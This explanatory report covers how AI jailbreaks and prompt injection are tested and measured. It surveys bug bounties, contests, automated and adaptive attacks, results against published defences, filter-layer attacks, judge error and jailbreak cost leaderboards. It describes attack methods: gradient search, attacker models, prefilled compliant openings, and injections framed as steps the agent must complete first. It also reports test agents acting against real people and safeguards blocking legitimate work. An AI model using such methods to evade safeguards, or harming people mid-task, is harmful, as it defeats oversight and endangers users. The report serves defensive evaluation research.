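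OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar feat in April 2026. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that applicants needed experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity. They had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The bounty covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Such narrow terms make it easy to decide who has won, but an unclaimed prize would have been no evidence about the website or the programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their products.

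### Open competitions

Competitions let many people attack many models under the same rules, which makes comparison easier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Many used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, so that it acts against its user. Of the 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 led an agent to break its rules. Hidden instructions worked more often than direct requests. The researchers then collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark, and most of the agents they tested with it broke a rule within 10 to 100 queries.

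Gray Swan, a security company, runs the platform that hosted that contest. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions since September 2024, with 147 models tested and over $1 million in prizes. In the latest, in November 2026, attempts succeeded between 0.3% of the time, against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4%, against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models have improved since the early contests, but competitors can still break the most resistant ones.

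Gray Swan reports that only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers achieved even one break. A large number of participants is therefore weak evidence of thorough testing. A company that invites 500 people may have recruited only a handful able to break its product, so it should report how skilled the participants were and how long they tried. Prizes also affect what gets tested, because competitors have good reason to repeat a method that already wins and little reason to explore dull failures that earn nothing.

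### Briefing the testers and recording their attempts

The brief for a red-team exercise can set exact targets or let testers explore. Anthropic gave testers ten questions to get the model to answer, which made it possible to tell whether anyone had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose their own subjects, and so collected harms that nobody had listed beforehand. Open-ended testing is most useful early, when the harms it finds can still become targets for later tests.

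The brief also has to protect people outside the exercise, especially when the target is an agent that can act on the internet. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and introduced live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Cutting the agents off from the internet would be safer, but it could make them look less capable than they are.

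Testers may need protection from the material they work with. Someone who tests for child abuse or incitement to suicide must imagine what an abuser would ask, type it, and then read the answer. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this differs from moderating content because the tester helps to create it. They look to other professions for remedies, such as the routines actors use to leave a disturbing role behind. Bullwinkel and colleagues want organisations to let testers step away and to provide mental-health support. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers in advance and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance. This reduces coverage, and the subjects that testers avoid may be the ones where a model behaves worst. Organisers can assign those subjects to trained volunteers in short shifts, but they shouldn't report an untested subject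 as one where they found no problems.

Gray Swan needed records of failed attempts as well as successful ones to find that one model breaks about forty times as often as another. Full records also show which subjects nobody tried.

### Rating the findings

If a model writes a program that scans a computer for security holes, a defender could use it to find and close the holes, and a criminal could use it to get in. Anthropic similarly notes that much of the daily work of security professionals copies what attackers do. Legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with whose permission, and a model often can't check either.

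In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, published by the data company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) give each conversation two scores. The first describes what the user asked for. Graders decide it from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious, and a harmless answer does the opposite. The second describes how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, judged by what the user would still have to supply. For example, someone with an explanation of an attack must still write the code and find a target, while someone with working code only needs the target.

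Neither score is enough alone. Scale rates a working scanner that could attack others as a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, but as a critical one if the user named a victim. Scoring only the response would miss this difference, and scoring only the request would miss whether the model helped. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, since an attacker may ask for a weapon in harmless-looking pieces.

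In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. A language model judged each response, marking it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

Those last two figures look excellent, but a model could get a perfect score of zero by refusing every question about security. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of the same topic, each riskier than the last, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. They argue that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker whom one model refuses can turn to a more permissive one. The argument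 holds even though Scale sells red-teaming and gains if developers accept that they need both kinds of test.

To study unnecessary refusals, Scale Labs collected 2,390 real interactions from a national contest in which American college students defend computer networks, because invented prompts may not resemble what defenders ask. The students had permission for their work, so the researchers could treat a refusal as a mistake without guessing at the user's motives.

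The finder and the company can also disagree about a rating. When a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 after its release, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general, public information, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product. An independent grader would make such a reply easier to believe.

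### Fixing and retesting

The quickest fix is to block the attack input that worked. It may also be the weakest, because an attacker can reword the request and use the same method. Retraining the model or adding a classifier can stop a wider range of attacks, but takes longer and may block legitimate users.

If testers repeat the original attack and it fails, they have shown only that the company fixed that attack. Showing whether the company also fixed the underlying weakness requires a new attempt by people who understand the method and are free to vary it. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

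OpenAI planned both kinds of retest for its next major model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes checks that old jailbreaks remain blocked and a new round of attacks by OpenAI's latest internal red-teaming systems. On the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A retest that counted only refusals would show the improvement but miss these interruptions, so testers should also repeat the legitimate requests to find out how much useful help the repair has blocked.

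Someone must eventually decide when to stop testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, with the aim of making an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. They don't expect the system to become unbreakable. By that standard, raising the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours would deter many casual misusers, but a well-funded group could easily spare a specialist for a day.

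## How do automated and adaptive attacks change the result?

A specialist who spends seven hours on a jailbreak tries a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts. A program can repeat those steps thousands of times, and its operator can tailor it to a particular defence. Many defences that stop nearly every attack on a published list fail against automated attacks tailored to them.

### How the attack programs work

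*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most automated attacks share. The program proposes an input, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts, updates its approach, and repeats. Human red-teamers do much the same thing more slowly.

An automated attack needs a score that separates near misses from hopeless attempts. If the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, and almost all of the early ones fail, the search is more or less guesswork. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a language model grade attempts from 1 to 10 in one of their attacks. Scores can also mislead. Another of their attacks scored highly by repeating the same string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. That revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

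The main families of attack differ in how they come up with new inputs. Gradient-guided search changes the input one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zou and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with a method called GCG. It adds a short string s to a harmful request and looks for the s that minimises

L(s) = −log P(compliant opening | request + s)

An automated attack can search for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. At each step, the program uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would raise that likelihood, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. A standard run has 500 steps of 512 tries each, so producing a string of about 20 tokens takes 256,000 tries. Some strings that Zou and colleagues found using open models also worked on closed ones.

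Gradient attacks on language models came from attacks on image classifiers, which change pixels very slightly. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and Nasr and colleagues still consider these attacks on language models unreliable. They recommend methods that work directly on text.

One automated method is to have a second language model write the attacks. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. In later versions, the attacking model reads each refusal and rewrites its request. This needs only ordinary text access and sometimes takes only a few dozen tries per request.

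Reinforcement learning also changes the attacking model's weights to make it better at attacking a particular target. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, with feedback after each, and ran 32 sessions for every case. They started from a model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence. Such an attacker can work from text alone, but theirs also used the target's output probabilities. Against one defence, it made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial successes and rapidly improved them, so stopping the test early would have made the defence look effective.

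Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attempts without changing the attacking model's weights. A language model rewrites some of the better attempts, a critic scores the results, and the program keeps the best while preserving some variety. Tree search is similar, but it branches out from promising attempts and drops unpromising branches. Both can work with text alone, although output scores help. Nasr and colleagues allowed their evolutionary search 800 queries per case. Successful attacks typically needed far fewer, with medians between 13 and 110 depending on the model and the defence.

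GCG is still a common baseline. The 2022 idea of using one model to attack another is also still in use, though its original form is less so. Researchers who test defended chatbots and agents now tend to use attackers that adapt to the system's replies, as the search and reinforcement-learning programs do.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

A static test uses inputs chosen in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

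| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model of its task or its rules | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% against RPO |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against Circuit Breakers, every case tried against StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate detector checks what goes into or comes out of the model | About 90% or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
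| Secret knowledge | A hidden check relies on information that the attacker supposedly lacks | Up to 95% against MELON, over 80% against Data Sentinel |

Changing the attack greatly changed the results for two of the prompt-based defences. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material to keep the model focused on that request. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and messages that an agent reads. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of its attacks presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user, so repeating the user's request did not protect the agent.

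The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it was, even before the adaptive attack, because it comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it.

None of the benchmark's static attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time. A company could therefore have added a useless filter to the model, run the benchmark and truthfully reported that no attack got through.

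Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences made models no more robust, yet the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47% when they added Spotlighting. Some of that drop may be luck, since the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and they expect that a larger search budget would overcome the defence. Still, Spotlighting may modestly help some models. PIGuard also did better than most defences, but with it in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

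The test of MELON gives a rough idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Keeping the design secret would have stopped some attacks, but most would still have succeeded. MELON runs an agent twice, once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the material as containing hidden instructions. A search that had no information about this design still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. With full information, the search soon produced instructions that took effect only in the run on the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

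The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. After each try, participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions. Together they beat every challenge. The participants and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%.

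That comparison favors the humans, because it compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. So in October 2025 the best human was only slightly ahead. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and much stronger models are now available, so the human lead may have disappeared since.

### Why a list of old attacks overstates robustness

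Attacks usually get onto a list of test attacks because they worked against an earlier model. By the time a tester uses the list, developers have had a chance to train on it and build filters around it, so a defence can block the familiar wording without removing the underlying weakness. In most machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its training examples may still be useful because many new cases resemble the old ones, but attackers have good reason to look for cases that don't. Researchers had learned this from image classifiers, where adaptive attacks regularly broke published defences, and Nasr and colleagues complain that the field forgot the lesson when it moved on to chatbots.

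An adaptive attacker can always try the old list first. A properly run adaptive test should therefore satisfy

success of adaptive attacks ≥ success of the fixed list

The gap between the two may be anywhere from nothing to nearly 100 percentage points, and the static result alone doesn't show which.

Asking for harmful help directly is an even weaker test than using a list. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked a leading Chinese open-weight model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they started its answer for it with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%. The method worked in every threat domain they tested.

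This attack needed no repeated attempts once somebody had the text. GCG makes 256,000 tries to find a string that gets a model to start by agreeing, while these testers supplied the start themselves. A company that runs a closed model can refuse to let customers write the beginning of an answer, but the developer of an open-weight model can't stop people who run their own copies, so a threat model for such a release has to include this attack. If the developer published only the 0.3%, the figure would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing about misuse from it.

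### Attacking several layers

Large companies combine a model's own refusals with filters, so a harmful request must get past several layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open version of such a pipeline to test how much the layers help. It combined Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with one filter on inputs and another on outputs. They set the filters so strictly that the pipeline blocked 15% of harmless requests. This favoured the defence but would be impractical for most products.

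They first tried standard attacks that don't account for filters. The strongest, PAP, uses persuasion techniques to rephrase a request, and it had 40 tries at each one. It succeeded on 0% of a set of requests that have no innocent use against the best pipeline, and a conventional evaluation might have stopped at that result.

The researchers then developed a separate attack for each layer. They used PAP to get requests past the model and searched for two reusable strings, one to get those requests past the input filter and another to get the answers past the output filter. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the same requests. Developing it took 507 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

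The method relies on the attacker knowing which layer blocked each failed attempt, and therefore which part to improve. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every layer even after one has blocked a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked it.

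Hiding this information may not be enough. In a second experiment, the researchers developed the strings against a simpler pipeline of their own and then used them on the original target. This took only 15 chip-hours and succeeded 33% of the time. However, they chose which strings to use by testing them on the target's individual filters. An attacker without access to those filters couldn't do this and might succeed less often. They also note that the transferred attack wouldn't work against output filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it.

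The layers did make the attack harder. PAP succeeded more often on the model alone than the combined attack did on the full pipeline, and it required no chip-hours to defeat filters. But the 0% result covered only attacks that weren't designed to get past the pipeline's filters.

### Defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of defences. Some agents settle on a plan before they read any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change which actions they take. The attack would have been bound to fail against these agents in most of the chosen scenarios. Other systems let the agent plan as it goes but check every action against a set of permissions. Both approaches are designed to limit the damage if an attacker fools the model.

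Some claims about these defences are also untested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of their headline results come from static benchmarks, as the 12 defences' results did. The paper's protocol, published in June, assumes an attacker who knows the permission rules. The attacker may optimise the wording of an injection, disguise where a piece of data came from, trick a person into approving an action, or look for indirect ways to leak information. Testers also record how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the defence slows it down.

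The researchers tried part of this protocol on Progent, which checks an agent's actions against rules that a language model writes and updates. Their adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as routine and already approved, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. They ran each test three times on a small open-weight agent.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
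|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but a capable adaptive attacker would use whichever worked better in each setting. That would have averaged about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instructions made them less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow them. They accept that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

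Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but it cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They acknowledge that they didn't run an optimised attack like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, or one that did its damage using only permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Until somebody runs such attacks, Progent's low figures are promising but don't show that this kind of defence is more robust than the 12 defences tested in that paper.

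### When a fixed test is enough

Real attackers have limited time, money and skill, so a test that assumes otherwise can make a useful defence look worthless. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be effective, not how hard it was to break. They defend assuming a well-resourced attacker as normal in security research, and argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of chips. That standard is fair for a paper that claims near-zero attack success, but too strict for a company deciding whether to install a cheap filter. The researchers themselves accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks.

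AI products can differ widely in how much they cost to break, even if an attacker with an unlimited budget could break all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that, among four leading models, the most expensive to jailbreak cost more than 100 times as much as the least expensive. But a finished attack is easy to copy, so a high cost deters attackers for longer if the company can detect and block the attack before it spreads.

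Fixed tests also give every model the same inputs, so a buyer can compare products and a developer can compare this month's version with last month's. Adaptive results are harder to compare because each attack is tailored to its target, and Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the 12 defences by their scores.

A fixed test is also good at catching regressions, which are old faults that return or that nobody fixed. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have found this in minutes by rerunning known attacks before release. Finding it afterwards is much less useful, since DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

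Free tools make this kind of checking easy. Garak, an open-source scanner backed by the chip company Nvidia, sends a model large collections of known attacks and uses automated detectors to flag failures. Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers build their own tests by combining prompts, programs that translate or re-encode them, and automated judges. It can also run conversations in which a second model adapts to the target's replies. With either tool, testers still have to decide which attackers matter to a particular business and tailor the attacks to the company's own filters. The automated detectors and judges can also be wrong. A clean garak report is therefore a reasonable condition for continuing with a release, but it is poor evidence that the product resists a determined attacker.

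A developer should run fixed tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its filters. Adaptive tests are worth the extra effort when a company introduces a new defence, claims that a product resists attack, or relies on a safeguard to prevent severe harm. Skilled people with full details of the defence should also take part, because they may try ideas that the attack program's scoring system would never reward.

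The company should publish the attackers' budget and what they knew along with the success rate, because "We tested against adaptive attacks" could describe a single handwritten template or 800 queries per case by a program given the design documents.

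## How is resistance to attack measured?

Most studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is slightly misleading, because testers usually count requests, not attacks. If they try each harmful request up to K times, then

Attack success rate at K tries = requests that succeeded at least once in K tries ÷ all requests tested

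A reader can't tell from the percentage alone which requests the testers chose, how many tries they allowed or who judged the answers. Changing any of these can greatly affect the figure, even when the model stays the same.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a request has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

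If each try at a request independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a 1% success rate on single tries could also mean that 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case trying each request 100 times would still succeed on only 1% of them. Trying each request once can't distinguish between these two cases.

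| How the requests differ | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chances vary widely around an average of 1% | 1% | 8% | 30% | 55% |

The last row is an invented example, but real models tend to look more like it than like the other two. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that attack success against several leading models rose with the number of tries roughly along a power law, much more slowly than the first row would suggest.

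Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed data from repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across requests rose more slowly because a small number of requests almost never succeeded. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which had no such requests to slow the average because every request succeeded within the allowed tries.

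This makes it possible to estimate the effect of many tries from a smaller number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameter α describes how quickly extra tries pay off. If testers have made n tries per request and want to know about N, the estimate is

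success at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The last row of the table uses a Beta distribution with α = 0.2. From its 30% at 100 tries, the formula gives 56% at 1,000, close to the exact 55%. In experiments, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

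Researchers still disagree about how attack success rises with the number of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and suggests that a faster rise at very large numbers of tries may come from using small sets of requests. An estimate for ten times as many tries is therefore safer than one for a million.

Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Anyone who used only first-try results to choose an attack for a long test would have chosen the wrong one.

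An attacker may succeed just by repeating a request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023. It complied with none of them on the first try. When they sent each one 100 times, unchanged, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to their strictest judge.

Newer models resist repeated requests much better. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to four leading models, with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Some of the difference from older models may be because each request was tried only ten times instead of 100.

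Extra tries add information only if they differ. A system set to always give its most likely answer may return the same refusal to the same prompt 100 times, and a report of "100 tries" would then describe only one distinct try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses as a quick check.

### Errors by the judge

Nguyen and colleagues got their 50% success rate by using a language model to judge whether each answer was specific and convincing. A cruder judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100% for the same experiment, even though some of those answers were incoherent. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

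The two judges' scores differed even more for attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The crude judge scored these at 96.0% and the stricter one at 2.7%, which placed them first and last, respectively, among the eight attacks. The researchers looked at 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

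FAR.AI used a more careful judge for its leaderboard. A language model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the number of harmful details, and an answer had to pass all three checks to count as a jailbreak. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers they considered safe (false positives) and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks (false negatives).

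If those error rates are right, anyone can correct an observed success rate for them. The judge's successes consist of the real jailbreaks it catches plus the safe answers it wrongly flags:

observed = true × (1 − FN) + (1 − true) × FP

Rearranging gives

true = (observed − FP) ÷ (1 − FN − FP)

An observed rate of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.023) ÷ (1 − 0.236 − 0.023), or about 64%.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new answers as on the labelled ones. FAR.AI's own figures give reasons to doubt the second assumption. The judge missed 11% of real jailbreaks about cyberattacks but 33% of those about biology. The labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on strongly defended models is unknown.

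The 23.6% miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI picked the answers. For the two weaker models, it balanced the sample between answers that the judge had counted as jailbreaks and answers that it had not. In a full test where most answers fail the judge's checks, the judge could miss more jailbreaks, and the real miss rate could be higher.

The correction also applies only to single answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe answers, and testers count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of 100 answers to a request. If the errors are independent, a model that never gives harmful help would have a measured attack success rate of about 90%. Testers who allow many tries should therefore have people check the flagged answers.

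A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both models truly succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. But it misses more real jailbreaks from one model and raises more false alarms about the other, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. To rule this out, testers need to check the judge separately on each model, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

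### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI built its leaderboard, published in July 2026, to compare how well different companies' safeguards resist the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by hiding it in a fictional document with gaps to fill in. The others add a persona, encode the text or send a follow-up message. Together, the blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

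The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They used 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were technical and didn't mention bad intentions, while the other half were openly harmful.

Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team used three stages for each model and domain:

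1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and again continue if it succeeds on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
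| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Random search is therefore a fair way to compare models, but it understates what a skilled attacker could do.

The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. The judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so an attack has to succeed on about 98% of requests to be likely to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third, so even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average.

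This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the expert's combinations did pass the threshold in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The companies also blocked most plain biology requests before they reached the model, which suggests they defend this domain more heavily. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed far less.

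### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, in which FAR.AI divided what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, however, and has to make sure that it works reliably. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what such an attacker would spend:

cost ≈ price per prompt × prompts per combination × combinations tried before one works

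A hypothetical attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the remaining combinations on 95 more requests each, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. If a tenth of the combinations pass the first check, the attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, prompts per combination. If one combination in 50 is good enough and each prompt costs 10 cents, finding one costs about 17.5 × 50 × $0.10, or $88.

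By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skips the quick first check would pay several times as much. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, while the appendix gives $206.

The price in the appendix also rises when the successful combinations are similar, on the grounds that ten versions of one trick expose less than ten different tricks. Similarity is a sensible thing to consider when judging how hard a model will be to fix, but it is less convincing as part of a price, because an attacker who picks combinations at random from the list will reach the first success just as soon either way.

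Timm and colleagues varied most of these assumptions and found that the models' ranking didn't change, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and leave out the time spent building it.

### When no attack works

The cost formula doesn't give a usable estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because dividing by zero successes gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead used the rule of three, which sets an upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate after n tries without a success. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all such combinations would. Using this upper limit in its cost formula, FAR.AI concluded that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 on average, if one exists.

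Even if only 0.3% of the more than 100 million available combinations worked, that would be over 300,000 jailbreaks, and an attacker could get lucky and find one early. The $14,200 minimum also depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If it had tried ten times as many and found nothing, the minimum would be about ten times as high for the same model. The figure is identical for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't be used to tell which is harder to break.

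It also covers only the attacks in the toolkit. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them against every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The leaderboard therefore shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstand common, ready-made jailbreaks better than their two rivals do, but it doesn't measure how much an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

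UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 is some evidence that adapting helps, although its testers could see inside the safeguards. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a program that rewrites its attacks succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5. Of those successes, 247 took only the program's first step, and the gains from further rewriting shrank quickly. These were individual successes, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find an attack that works on most requests in a domain.

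### The same request with and without an attack

A success rate under attack doesn't show how much of the harm is due to the attack, since some models also give harmful answers to plain requests. MLCommons therefore sends each request with and without an attack and reports the difference, called the Resilience Gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, published in October. It covers eight open-weight models and 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, and its results include 11 kinds of jailbreak.

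The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. The overall gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but the new version uses different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that models have become safer.

| Category | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap (points) |
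|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The largest gaps appeared in the categories where models were safest on plain requests. Maple and colleagues reason that a jailbreak can make the most difference where models normally refuse. However, each category's starting figure is based on only 192 answers (24 plain requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

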